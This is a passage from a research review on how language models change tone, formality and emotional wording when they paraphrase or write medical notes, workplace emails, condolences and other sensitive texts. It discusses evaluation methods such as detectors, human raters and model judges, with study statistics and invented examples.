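The model learned more than the list. On notes that all contained a listed term, sometimes used harmlessly, as in a "junky" cough, it had an F1 score of 0.896, averaged over the two labels, compared with 0.340 for a keyword search. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms.

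The model's F1 score was much lower, at 0.759, on 288,130 notes from another health system, where only 0.72% had the stigmatising label. A program that never flagged anything would be 99.28% accurate there, so accuracy is of little use as a measure. The F1 score for non-stigmatising notes must have been close to 1, so for the two classes to average 0.759, the score for stigmatising notes must have been about 0.52. Judging by its results on a balanced sample, the model caught at least 95% of the stigmatising notes, so only slightly more than a third of its flags can have been correct. Tone errors may also be rare in ordinary use, in which case a detector for them would have the same difficulty.

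Results also depend heavily on how researchers set up the model. Xavier, Carrington and Lambert (2026), in *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models*, gave 3,643 notes to two small Llama models without training them for the task. Two people had labelled each note independently, and a third settled disagreements. At the lowest temperature, the larger model caught 15.2% of the stigmatising notes with only an instruction. With six labelled examples in the prompt, it caught 94.1% but wrongly flagged more than half of the neutral notes. This set-up was still the most accurate, at 70.2%. The smaller model caught 2% without examples.

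*Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* (Chen, Alfred and Cohen, 2025) used 5,043 sentences that all contained a suspect word such as "noncompliant". Annotators had judged from the context whether each sentence portrayed the patient's behaviour negatively, which a keyword search alone could not have determined. The best model scored an F1 of 0.858 with no examples in the prompt and 0.901 with 32. A model trained on 3,543 labelled sentences scored 0.931.

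The models in these studies are small or old by current standards, and newer ones would probably do better. A detector of this type can respond to a single word, which is an advantage over a similarity score. But it responds to the type of fault it was trained on, so there is little reason to expect a detector of blame in medical notes to flag "expired" in a message to a daughter.

### Human raters

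A human rater can read the original and the paraphrase and judge whether any wording is wrong for the intended reader. The rater answers yes or no, or gives a score from 1 to 5. Researchers usually ask at least two raters so that they can check whether the ratings agree.

Simple percentages exaggerate agreement when errors are rare. In this invented example, two raters check 100 paraphrases for tone errors:

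| | Rater B: error | Rater B: fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: error | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Rater A: fine | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 88 of the 100. But each rater calls 90% of the paraphrases fine, so they would often agree even if they answered at random. The expected chance agreement is 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa measures how far they exceed it:

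$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.88 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.33$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0.33 describes these raters more fairly, because of the 16 paraphrases that at least one of them objected to, both objected to only four.

The annotators of Chen and colleagues' sentences agreed closely, with an average kappa above 0.9, while agreement between the two main annotators in Chataigner and colleagues' audit was not far above chance on synonyms. The tasks differed in many ways, but the gap is probably partly because the first group had a detailed framework for what counted as stigmatising. Clear rules make raters more consistent, but that consistency can't show that the rules match what a patient or a mourner would feel.

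Low agreement may also reflect real differences between readers. A clinician who writes "expired" every week may not notice it, while a bereaved reader may find it unbearable. A crowd worker, paid to judge many short texts online, may see that the word is odd without feeling anything about it. Studies that directly compare these three groups on the same paraphrases seem to be lacking. However, Chen and colleagues cite a survey in which 10% of patients felt judged or offended by something in their medical records. Most of the clinicians who wrote those passages presumably thought they were acceptable.

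Averaging ratings can hide disagreement between raters. If nine out of ten raters accept a word and the tenth, who has just lost a parent, objects to it, the average will still favour the word. The tenth rater's opinion is probably the most useful one for a condolence letter.

### Model judges

A model judge receives a text and a set of criteria and returns a score or a label. It is much cheaper than a human expert and can check for whatever the prompt describes, including a poorly chosen word.

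*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) compared four language models acting as judges with three human experts who had formal psychiatric training. The study used 1,000 conversations in which somebody described a problem. Each had ten replies, nine from different language models and one from a human. The judges and experts scored every reply from 1 to 5 on seven attributes. To avoid bias, the researchers left out the scores a judge gave to its own model's replies.

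They measured agreement with two versions of the intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement. Consistency measures only whether the judge and the experts put the nine remaining sources of replies in the same order. Absolute agreement also measures whether they gave similar scores. The table shows the range across the four judges.

| Attribute | Judge's average minus experts' average | Consistency | Absolute agreement |
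|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | +0.25 to +0.77 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.48 to 0.84 |
| Informativeness | −0.14 to +0.46 | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.68 to 0.92 |
| Empathy | +0.58 to +0.82 | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.29 to 0.50 |
| Safety | +0.12 to +0.25 | 0.26 to 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.60 |

The judges were too generous about empathy, giving between 4.6 and 4.8 where the experts gave an average of about 4.0. Scores that high leave little room to distinguish a good reply from an excellent one. Their rankings for empathy look almost as good as those for informativeness, but they are much less certain. GPT-4o's consistency on empathy was 0.84, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33 to 0.89.

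Guidance and informativeness concern whether a reply offers clear steps and useful suggestions, and they are the closest of the seven attributes to factual accuracy, which none of them measured directly. The low figures for safety may be partly a statistical effect, because the experts gave nearly every source a high score, leaving little difference to rank.

These correlations also come from averages over all the conversations, so a judge could rank nine models correctly and still miss "expired" in a particular reply. The study's mean squared errors, which appear to come from individual replies, are a better guide to that risk. They imply that the judge's scores typically differ from the experts' by 1.1 to 1.2 points for empathy and 0.9 to 1.0 for informativeness on a five-point scale. An error of that size could easily hide the effect of one poorly chosen word.

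Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies and found that LLM judges' agreement with experts varied widely. In the studies they compared, raw agreement ranged from 0.66 to 0.96, Cohen's kappa from 0.59 to 0.88, and correlation from 0.40 to 0.94. Judges tended to do well on narrow tasks with explicit criteria and worse on open-ended counselling. In one study of counselling replies, GPT-4o's scores correlated with experts' scores at only 0.48.

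The choice of human standard can matter as much as the choice of judge. In one study in the review, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51%. Another study reported 80% raw agreement but a kappa of 0.59, a gap like the one in the invented table above.

Li and colleagues also describe judges that reward fluent writing despite factual errors, or treat an assertive tone as a sign of professional competence. A judge that favors an assertive tone might score "distressing relationship dissolution" more highly. Judges can also miss the same errors as models from the same family, so a judge related to the paraphraser may not flag a word that it would have used itself.

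## How language models shift tone when they rewrite text

When people ask a language model to reword a text without mentioning style, the new version is usually more polite, more formal and less personal than the original. It also often contains more emotional words. The evidence comes from studies of web sentences, student essays, office emails and similar writing. Few of the writers were in distress, so the studies show general tendencies but not how models reword a message about a death.

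### Harsh and informal wording

In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) collected 599 slurs, slang words and other expressions from dictionaries and found 23,347 web sentences that contained them. They then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, paraphrase each sentence three times. The prompt asked only for a paraphrase. The model refused outright just 232 times in 70,041 attempts. In one sentence, the writer greeted the reader with a homophobic slur. Two of the three paraphrases replaced the slur with "individual", which removed the insult but produced a greeting that hardly anybody would use.

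Ten native English speakers with a background in linguistics rated a sample of 1,250 sentences and one paraphrase of each, without knowing which texts were paraphrases. Their scale had four steps: 1 for formal or polite, 2 for informal, 3 for derogatory, meaning insulting to a person or group, and 4 for taboo, meaning obscene or highly offensive. The researchers then calculated the mean shift for each step:

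$$\Delta_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i=1}^{N_c}(\hat{c}_i - c)$$

Here $c$ is the step of the original sentences, $N_c$ is the number of pairs whose original was at step $c$, and $\hat{c}_i$ is the step of the paraphrase in pair $i$. A negative result means the paraphrases were milder on average.

| Original | Mean shift | Stayed the same | Moved towards polite | Moved towards taboo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
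| Formal or polite | +0.16 | 87.1% | Not possible | 12.9% |
| Informal | −0.38 | 51.8% | About 43% | About 5% |
| Derogatory | −0.87 | 37.9% | 58.9% | 3.2% |
| Taboo | −1.7 | 15.6% | 84.4% | Not possible |

The approximate figures for informal sentences follow from their mean shift and the share that stayed the same.

The ends of the scale account for some of this pattern. A polite sentence can't move down and a taboo sentence can't move up, so even random changes would raise polite sentences and lower taboo ones. If each paraphrase were equally likely to land on any of the four steps, the mean shifts would be +1.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, from the lowest step to the highest. Instead, taboo sentences fell about ten times as far as polite ones rose. Informal sentences also fell, although random changes would have raised them because they have two steps above them and only one below.

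Inconsistent rating could also produce a fall without any real change. If a rater happens to label a borderline sentence taboo, its paraphrase will probably get a milder label even if the wording is just as strong. But errors like this should move about as many pairs from informal to taboo as from taboo to informal. Bowker's test checks whether they do, by comparing the traffic in each direction between every two steps:

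$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i<j}\frac{(n_{ij} - n_{ji})^2}{n_{ij} + n_{ji}}$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of pairs that went from step $i$ to step $j$. Four steps give six such comparisons, and the total would exceed 12.6 by chance only one time in 20. Ferrara and colleagues got 138.3. The ends of the scale probably exaggerate the shifts for polite and taboo sentences, but they can't explain the general movement towards politeness.

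The scale combines offensiveness with formality. Few readers would regret losing a slur, but a shift from informal to polite may only make a sentence stiffer, and this is the more worrying change for personal writing. Ferrara and colleagues treat any mean shift smaller than 0.5 as negligible. That would include the −0.38 for informal sentences, even though roughly 43% of them became formal or polite. If a teenager writes that her gran "was a right laugh", a polite version could easily lose what she most wanted people to remember.

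A model judge might not detect the shift. Six small open models labeled the same sentences, and the best matched the experts' label only 52% of the time. Three of the six tended to give a paraphrase the same label as its original.

### Emotional wording

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with people revising the same texts, to account for the changes that any revision makes. In 2021, before ChatGPT was released, 86 university students wrote essays for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and wrote a second draft. The researchers gave the first drafts and the comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. Some prompts asked for a general revision, while others asked only for minimal edits or grammar corrections.

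They counted parts of speech and used an emotion lexicon to count emotional words. The table shows the changes from the first draft when the instruction was a general request to revise the essay.

| Kind of word | Students' revisions | Models' revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Usually under 5% | 37% to 54% more |
| Associated with trust | Usually under 5% | 17% to 53% more |
| Negative | Usually under 5% | 24% to 38% more |
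| Adjectives | Usually under 5% | 57% to 90% more |
| Pronouns | Usually under 5% | 40% to 60% fewer |

Asking for minimal edits helped only a little. The models still used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns, and added emotional words. The emotional changes were larger without the expert's comments, which suggests that specific guidance restrains a model somewhat.

Part of the increase in emotional language may come from the models removing other words. The researchers measured density, the share of all words that carry an emotion, which rises when a text loses words like "I" and "the". But if such words made up a fifth of an essay and a model deleted half of them, the density of emotional words would rise by 11%, well short of the increases in the table.

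The lexicon probably also counts words for accidents and safety as emotional, even when the writer is calmly weighing evidence. So an increase in negative words could mean that a model stated the risks more forcefully rather than made the essay sadder.

Even a grammar correction could change the attitude of a text. One student had concluded that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps" America was not ready for self-driving cars. When asked to fix the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It replaced "perks" and "cons" with the more formal "benefits" and "drawbacks", and deleted "perhaps". It also reversed the comparison but kept the conclusion that America wasn't ready, so the argument no longer made sense.

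Rewriting does not always add emotional words. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from papers on language technology, using prompts that colleagues and students said they used. The rewritten passages had longer, more complex words and a less varied vocabulary, but the results for emotion words were mixed. A model may add fewer emotional words where the genre has little use for them.

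### How harsh words can fall while emotional words rise

Harshness and emotion are different properties, so a rewrite can reduce one and increase the other. Suppose a woman writes, "Dad died and the bloody hospital didn't even ring me." A model might turn this into "I am deeply saddened by my father's passing and disappointed by the hospital's lack of communication." The rewrite would rate as milder on Ferrara and colleagues' scale because it drops the swear word. It would probably score higher for emotion on an emotion lexicon because "saddened" and "disappointed" both name feelings.

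Yet the rewrite sounds less angry. The woman never names her anger, but "bloody" and "even" make it obvious. The model replaced those words with the names of other feelings, such as disappointment, which is a much weaker response to a hospital that failed to ring. A rewrite can therefore use more emotional words and still lose the emotion that mattered most to the writer.

The shift also depends on the tone of the original text. The web sentences in Ferrara and colleagues' study were often offensive, so a model that tends towards a moderately warm and polite style would tone them down. The student essays were arguments about transport, and the same tendency would make them warmer and more emphatic. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may favour wording that most people find convincing, which might explain why their models' essays became more analytical as well as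 more emotional.

### Formality and empathy in workplace emails

For *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026) built a game in which players write emails as a human resources officer at a fictional company. In one scenario, they must refuse a new employee a private office without dampening his enthusiasm for the job. The study analysed more than 600 emails, some written by people, some by models, and some drafted by people and rewritten by models. Gemini 3 Flash scored each paragraph from 1 to 7 for both formality and empathy, defined as how far the email tried to understand and help its recipient. Human annotators' scores agreed well with the model's.

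The models' own emails were mostly formal and empathetic. People's emails varied much more, and some were both casual and curt. When models rewrote people's emails, they made them more formal and empathetic, and the emails that were furthest from that style changed the most. This is partly because an email that already scores close to 7 has little room to rise. But random changes would have made the emails that were already formal and empathetic more varied, and would not have shifted the others towards that style.

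The researchers then tried to get the opposite style from one model, Qwen 3 30B. They asked it to rewrite models' emails so that they would score 1 out of 7 on both measures, and it failed. It did better when the prompt included casual, unempathetic emails by people as examples, although many of its attempts still missed. The researchers also measured how improbable the model found different kinds of email, using perplexity:

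$$\text{Perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln P(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the words or pieces of words in the email, and $P$ is the probability the model assigns to each one, given those before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 10 equally likely words.

| Emails | No examples in the prompt | With examples |
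|---|---|---|
| Casual and unempathetic, by the model | 2.45 | 2.38 |
| Casual and unempathetic, by people | 38.96 | 10.80 |
| Other emails by people | 16.18 | 14.63 |

People's writing is generally less predictable to the model than its own, but when the model was given no examples, the casual, unempathetic emails were by far the least predictable. This result comes from one fairly small model, and many of those emails were dismissive because the players had become annoyed with the game. A plain text such as "Dad's dead. Funeral Friday." need not be dismissive and is fine to send to a brother, but it would probably also score low on both measures. A model that assigns such wording a low probability is likely to pad it with sympathy and full sentences.

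The formal, empathetic style did well in the game. People's emails succeeded 23.5% of the time, compared with 48% and 54% for the two best models, and rewriting a person's email usually improved its chances. However, GPT-4o played the recipients and decided which emails succeeded, so the higher success rates show how a model responded to the tone that models tend to use. Real employees might have reacted differently.

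Newer models may be better at judging tact. Nguyen and colleagues found that weaker judge models preferred blunter emails. In the office scenario, weaker models favoured emails that discouraged the employee from negotiating by reminding him of his higher salary. Stronger models judged these emails unfavourably, as did the researchers, who considered the reminder tactless and passive-aggressive. But a model that recognises a tactless email may still change the tone of a plain one when rewriting it.

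### Why a neutral request brings formal wording

When a prompt mentions no reader or occasion, the model has to rely on the source text or on a default register, and some evidence suggests that the default is formal. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models compare pairs of countries on questions such as which has "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy. The models explained their reasoning before choosing. Some prompts presented the task as part of a news article, school essay, Reddit post or vlog (video diary) script, while neutral prompts gave no setting.

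The researchers looked in the reasoning for features of formal English, such as long words, words of Latin origin, passive verbs and nominalisations (actions expressed as nouns, as in "relationship dissolution"). On these measures, the neutral responses resembled the news articles and school essays. The Reddit and vlog responses had five to ten times as many contractions. Neutral prompts also produced the most hedges, such as "perhaps" and "seems". On the more subjective questions, stock phrases such as "rich tapestry" were most common in the neutral and news responses and about half as common in the Reddit and vlog ones.

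When the prompt left out the setting, the models wrote formally, as if for a teacher or an editor, instead of using neutral language. They answered the same questions much less formally when the prompt mentioned a vlog, so the formality didn't come only from the topic, even though comparing two countries resembles a school exercise.

Trhlik and colleagues didn't ask for rewrites, in which the source text also indicates the register. GPT-4o-mini made many of Ferrara and colleagues' informal sentences polite, even though the source text should have helped it match their register. Naming the reader, as in "reword this text to my sister", might help more.

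The wording of the request affects the result. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi et al., 2025) shows how GPT-3.5 rewrote a story whose narrator is strapped to a chair. In the source, the straps creak "each time I jerked against them". When the prompt asked for plain language, the narrator "tried to break free". A request for a simple rephrasing produced a similar version, "as I struggled against them". When the prompt asked for an academic style, the straps squeaked "during attempted movement", which removes the narrator and most of the fear. Academic style is an extreme case, but it shows how much a change of register can obscure the danger someone is in.

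### What a rewrite removes about its writer

Readers who know a writer also notice whether a message sounds like her. Sourati and colleagues tested whether rewriting a text removes features that reveal something about its author. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite several collections of texts by people who had answered psychological questionnaires. The most relevant collection has 711 short essays in which 57 American online workers reacted to news articles. Their questionnaire measured four aspects of empathy, including personal distress, which is roughly a tendency to become anxious when other people suffer.

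The researchers trained classifiers on the original texts to predict whether an author had scored high or low on each aspect. The average F1 score for empathy was 0.657 on the originals and 0.603 on the rewrites, compared with 0.541 for random guessing. Rewriting removed nearly half of the classifiers' advantage over guessing. The classifiers were also more likely to underestimate an author's empathy, though not their personal distress, from the rewrites than from the originals.

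This is consistent with the emails becoming more empathetic, because Nguyen and colleagues rated the concern an email expressed for its recipient, while Sourati and colleagues tried to infer a lasting trait of the writer. A model can add the same sympathetic phrases to everyone's message, which makes it harder to tell who is sympathetic.

Sourati and colleagues also examined links between kinds of words and traits, and highlighted nine links with empathy in the original texts. In the rewrites, the link between emotional words and personal distress was no longer statistically significant, and neither was the link between empathy-related words and a tendency to become absorbed in fiction. The other seven remained, including one between personal distress and words that mark a difference.

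A lost link may have weakened only slightly. The researchers counted the link between extraversion and pronouns as lost when its correlation fell from 0.064 to 0.055, which was just too small to be statistically significant. Both correlations are too weak to judge an individual by. The evidence on distress is also indirect, because the questionnaire measured a general tendency in people paid to react to the news. It doesn't show that a rewrite would hide signs of distress in somebody who was grieving or in danger.

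The evidence that rewriting makes different writers sound alike is stronger. Sourati and colleagues scored each text's complexity using measures such as the variety of its words and the length of its grammatical links. Most of their rewrites reduced the spread of these scores. When Llama 3 rephrased 1,000 stories from Reddit, the variance fell by about half. The scores don't measure tone, but a similar narrowing of tone would explain why the emails converged. It could also make a message sound false to the people closest to its writer. For example, a man may doubt that his sister wrote a message about their father if it says she is "deeply saddened", a phrase she has never used about herself.

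### What may carry over to distressed writing

The shift towards formal and polite wording is the most likely to affect distressed writing, because it appears in several kinds of text and with models from several companies. Personal writing may be especially affected. In *Quantifying the Risks of LLM- and Tool-assisted Rephrasing to Linguistic Diversity*, Wang and Spitz (2025) rephrased 819 paragraphs from eight kinds of text with six language models and four writing tools, such as Grammarly. They measured vocabulary overlap with Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the number that appear in either. "My father died on Sunday" and "My father passed away on Sunday" share four of seven distinct words, so their similarity is 0.57.

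Grammarly kept most of the original vocabulary, with an average score of 0.90, while all six language models scored below 0.6. On average, the models also changed the meaning more than the tools did, as measured with one set of embeddings. These changes were greatest in literature, social media posts, interview transcripts and speeches. Three of those four often record a person speaking or writing informally, as messages about grief or illness do. The models also shortened the texts on average, which can remove tactful wording. Wang and Spitz didn't measure tone, so their study doesn't show whether the new wording is colder.

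The increase in emotional words is less certain to carry over to grief, medical and crisis writing, because it was large in the student essays but inconsistent in the scientific passages. A message about a death may also prompt a model to write in the style of a condolence card, but none of these studies tested this. The studies used models that are now well behind the best, so they don't show how the latest models behave.

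Some writers and readers will welcome the shift. Miletić and Falk showed 20 researchers pairs of scientific passages, each an original and its rewrite. On a scale from −2 to 2, where negative scores favour the rewrite, the average was −0.44 for clarity and −0.25 for excitement, but only −0.12 for authenticity. In an experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, people who relied heavily on a model to write an essay said the essay sounded less like them, but they were about as satisfied with it as people who had written without a model. A bereaved person might likewise send a rewrite that she knows doesn't sound like her, especially if she is too tired to write another.

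Whether the woman should use a formal version of her complaint depends partly on who will read it. It might get a quicker answer from the hospital, where a clerk has to establish what happened and who failed to ring. Her brother already knows what happened, and "disappointed by the hospital's lack of communication" would probably sound to him as if she were hiding how angry she was.

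## Grief: condolences, obituaries and replies to the bereaved

A condolence contains almost no new information, and bereaved people read it to see whether somebody understands. Most of the studies below concern replies that people or models wrote from scratch to someone in distress, so they are indirect evidence about paraphrase.

### Levels of comfort

The communication researcher Brant Burleson built his account of comforting around person-centredness. As Zdybel (2015) explains in *Emotional Support*, a person-centred message openly acknowledges a distressed person's point of view, elaborates on it and treats it as legitimate. The traditional scale has nine levels, which researchers group into low, moderate and high. Low messages deny the feeling or tell the person to get over it, moderate ones acknowledge it in general terms, and high ones name it and help the person explore it.

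The table shows an invented condolence at each level.

| Level | Wording | What the writer does with her grief |
|---|---|---|
| High | I'm so sorry your dad died. Sundays must be awful now that he doesn't ring. Tell me about him if you'd like to. | Names what hurts and invites her to talk about it |
| Moderate | I am so sorry for the loss of your father. Sundays must be a difficult time. I am here if you would like to talk. | Acknowledges it in general terms |
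| Low | I was sorry to hear of your father's passing. Sundays will soon get easier. It may help to talk about happier things. | Predicts that it will fade and steers her away from it |

Each version is a fairly close paraphrase of the one above it. All three are polite and mention the death, Sundays and talking. The moderate version has the more formal wording that models tend to use when paraphrasing. It also leaves out "he doesn't ring", which was the reason Sundays hurt. The low version replaces a guess about how she feels with a promise that she will soon feel better.

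A drop from moderate to low person-centeredness probably matters more than a drop from high to moderate. *The Role of Person-Centered Messages, Parallel Disclosures, and Reactance* describes two experiments on supportive messages about a parent's death. Moderately person-centered messages provoked less reactance, the urge to resist being told what to think or feel, than low ones. People also rated moderate messages as better support than low ones, and as effective as high ones.

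In *How do qualities of supportive conversations affect heart rate*, 69 bereaved adults talked to research assistants who offered different levels of support. Judging by their heart rates, those who received highly person-centred support recovered from stress faster than the others. The sample was small, but a paraphrase that makes a highly person-centred message only moderately so may comfort a reader less, even if the reader rates it just as highly.

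The right level may also depend on who is writing. *Perceived effectiveness of grief comforting messages moderated by closeness* proposes that moderate messages may work better than high ones when the writer is less close to the bereaved person. If so, a colleague's "I'm sorry for your loss" needs no improvement, and a model that expanded it into reflections on the bereaved person's loneliness would intrude. Printed cards, whose writers can't know the details of a particular relationship, keep a similar distance. *When You Care Enough to Send the Very Best* (2019) coded the messages in 100 sympathy cards and found more moderate messages than high ones.

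Even very good comforters mostly say ordinary things. *Mapping the terrain of person-centered supportive conversations* coded 223 conversations in which trained listeners comforted someone who was upset. When listeners aimed for a high level of person-centeredness, only 24% of their turns reached it. A good condolence may likewise depend on one or two specific sentences, so a paraphrase could do a lot of damage just by making those sentences general.

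Well-meant remarks can still hurt. PsyPost's *Condolences study reveals what not to say when consoling the bereaved* reports on interviews in which bereaved people complained of religious explanations such as "It was God's will", comparisons with other people's grief, inappropriate questions and advice. A model's paraphrase could easily add a religious belief that the reader may not share, for example by changing "he died" to "he has gone to a better place".

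### Misplaced positivity

Almajed and ALdayel (2025), in *Incongruent Positivity*, measured how often supportive replies are too positive for the situation. They classed 379 posts from Reddit forums on grief and stress as severe, and 366 from forums on general and relationship advice as mild. For each post, they kept the highest-ranked human reply and generated a second reply with Llama 3.2 1B, a 2024 model with only about a billion parameters.

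Two trained annotators labelled each reply without being told whether a person or the model had written it. A reply could have more than one of these faults:

- Dismissive: it brushes the concern aside or implies that the person is overreacting, as in "take a deep breath and move on".
- Minimising: it makes the trouble sound smaller, often with generic advice such as drinking more water.
- Unrealistic: it offers impractical hope, such as telling a student who has failed a test three times that self-belief will fix everything.

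On mild posts, 56.8% of people's replies were minimising, compared with 19.4% of the model's. The next table gives the results for severe posts.

| Label | People's replies | Model's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissive | 7.0% | 15.4% |
| Minimising | 26.8% | 33.0% |
| Unrealistic | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| No fault, according to the main text | 76.1% | 20.0% |
| Total | 110.4% | 68.9% |

These figures can't all be right. If 76.1% of people's replies had no fault, at most 23.9% could be minimising. The percentages for the model's replies are also impossible, because every reply should have at least one label, so they should add up to at least 100%.

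The main text probably attached the "no fault" figures to the wrong groups. An appendix gives 64.2% for people's replies to severe posts, which would bring their total to 98.5%. The main text gives 51.0% for the model's replies to mild posts, but if that figure belongs to severe posts, the model's total becomes 99.9%. On this reading, 64% of people's replies to severe posts and 51% of the model's had no fault, so the model still did worse, but by 13 percentage points instead of 56.

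The difference in dismissive replies doesn't depend on this correction. The model wrote about 58 and people wrote about 27, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in minimising replies is small enough that it could be due to chance.

The annotators also agreed much less about severe posts, where their average Cohen's kappa for these labels was 0.31, compared with 0.88 on mild posts. Almajed and ALdayel attribute this to the difficulty of interpreting replies to someone in great distress. "It will get easier" may comfort one mourner but belittle another. Random labelling mistakes would usually make people and the model look more alike, so they don't easily explain why the model had twice as many dismissive replies. If the annotators shared a dislike of the model's style, that might explain the difference.

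Annotators also chose which of the two replies gave more emotional relief. On mild posts they preferred the model's reply 65.8% of the time. On severe posts they preferred the person's reply 50.1% of the time and the model's 1.6%. These figures are also incomplete, because the four possible answers for severe posts add up to only 84.2%. But even if every missing answer had favoured the model, annotators would still have preferred the person's reply by 50% to about 17%.

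The severe group combines grief with stress, so the study gives no rates for grief alone. A person overwhelmed by work and a person whose mother has died may need different replies, even if both express distress in their posts.

### Training on emotional replies

Almajed and ALdayel then tested whether training on replies that expressed more emotion would help. They fine-tuned (further trained) two other small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, using two sets of 1,047 replies each. One set expressed little or no emotion, and the other expressed moderate or strong emotion.

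Replies from models trained on the more emotional examples were more often labelled as minimising. The share reached 62.1% for Mistral on mild posts and 53.4% for Llama on severe ones. Training on the less emotional examples produced more replies with no fault, 58.4% and 54.2% in the same two cases. The researchers suggest that emotional examples may teach a model to give general reassurance, which can make a problem sound smaller.

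This result is weak because the classifier that assigned the labels was inaccurate. In tests, it marked 88.9% of the replies that were not minimising as minimising, and gave the "no fault" label to 91.7% of the replies that should not have had it. A classifier that puts both labels on nearly everything would assign them about equally often, and the published percentages are fairly close to that. The classifier used here also missed 60% of dismissive replies, so the low rate of dismissiveness reported after training (below 5%) may not be real.

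### Newer models and the mourner's own words

Larger and newer models can do much better. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 49 models in emotional support conversations. GPT-5.5 played the people who needed support, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the replies from 1 to 10 on nine qualities.

A 31-year-old man wrote to Claude Opus 4.5 three months after his partner's miscarriage. The couple had already picked a name. Everyone asked him how she was doing, and he would answer, then go and sit in his truck. Claude told him that his grief was real, then asked how he and his partner were coping together. He replied that the question made him feel he was supposed to make it about her. "I just wanted someone to say I lost him too," he wrote.

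Claude answered the father, "You lost him too. You lost your son," repeating his words with only the pronouns changed. He then told Claude the baby's name, Milo, which he hadn't said aloud in weeks. A looser paraphrase, such as "Your feelings of loss are equally valid", would have agreed with him without saying what he had asked to hear.

In one conversation, GPT-5.4-pro restated a widower's words slightly more freely. He told the model how his wife used to hum along to the radio, and said that he missed "somebody in the next room getting the words wrong". The model wrote back about "Somebody getting the lyrics wrong in the next room", and mentioned the soup and the towels he had described. "Lyrics" is a little less plain than "words", but the model kept the details specific to his memory.

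GPT-5.4-nano, a smaller model, did less well with the father. It began each reply with "Oh friend" and offered to "reframe" his fear that he would never stop grieving once he started. Huang and colleagues compared three models on his story, and the average scores were 9.89 for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.89 for GPT-5.4 and 7.89 for GPT-5.4-nano.

These scores should be read with caution. Claude's was nearly perfect even though its first question went wrong and the father had to correct it. The same company made the judge and the winner. In a separate check on 65 conversations between real people, the judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.17 with how empathic the people seeking help found their supporters.

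Mistakes can also go unnoticed when a model plays the mourner. GPT-5.4 told the father that he was "already loving her", though he hadn't said whether the baby was a girl or a boy. GPT-5.5, playing the father, accepted "her" and named the baby Mara. A real father who had lost a son might have stopped writing.

The leading models were weakest at holding back advice, averaging 8.28, compared with 9.60 for handling signs of danger. The bereaved people in PsyPost's report complained about advice, among other things. A simple instruction to reflect and validate, and not to advise unless asked, raised GPT-5's score for restraint from 5.91 to 9.32, though two judges from other companies measured smaller gains of 1.5 to 1.7 points. People who want a model to listen may therefore get a better reply if they tell it so.

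### A template for empathy

Language models usually restate what a person said when comforting them. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, compared replies to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Three models, including GPT-4 Turbo, paraphrased the poster in at least 97% of their replies, and paid writers with a background in psychology did so in 91%.

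The models' replies also usually followed the same order. They first paraphrased the poster and validated their feelings, sometimes expressing sympathy, then moved on to advice, information and more paraphrase. This pattern matched 88% to 92% of the models' replies and 61% of the paid writers'. In a second set of 1,000 posts, newer models gave less advice but still paraphrased almost every time.

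Independent raters found the models' replies more empathic than the paid writers' by about 0.4 standard deviations, a moderate difference. But a rating of one reply doesn't show how the pattern would feel to a widow who receives 20 condolences in a week, several of them with the same structure.

In the first comparison, 17% of the paid writers described a similar experience of their own, while none of the models did. In the larger set, 68% of popular replies by ordinary Reddit users included one. A model can't honestly say that it has lost a father too, so when it drafts a condolence for a sender who has, it may leave out an experience the sender could have shared.

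People also misjudge tone when they comfort someone. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) asked 968 people to comfort a language model playing someone in trouble. In one of the five scenarios, a family member had died. The researchers classed 22% of their 16,975 messages as misattuned, for example because they gave unwanted advice or dismissed the other person's emotions. One person wrote, "You just need to move on." A faithful paraphrase of that sentence would preserve the fault, so a good paraphrase of a condolence may sometimes need to change its tone.

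### Drafting obituaries

An obituary has a more settled form than a condolence, which makes it easier for a model to imitate. In a 2023 newsletter for the journalism institute Poynter, prompted by the Brandon Hunter obituary, Kristen Hare considered whether AI could help families write their own obituaries. Hare, who writes obituaries for the *Tampa Bay Times*, would not use AI for those reported by journalists. But a family has to assemble dates, relatives and achievements while exhausted, and a newspaper may charge a lot to print the result. At least three tools for helping families with the writing, Tribute, Empathy and Obituare, were already available.

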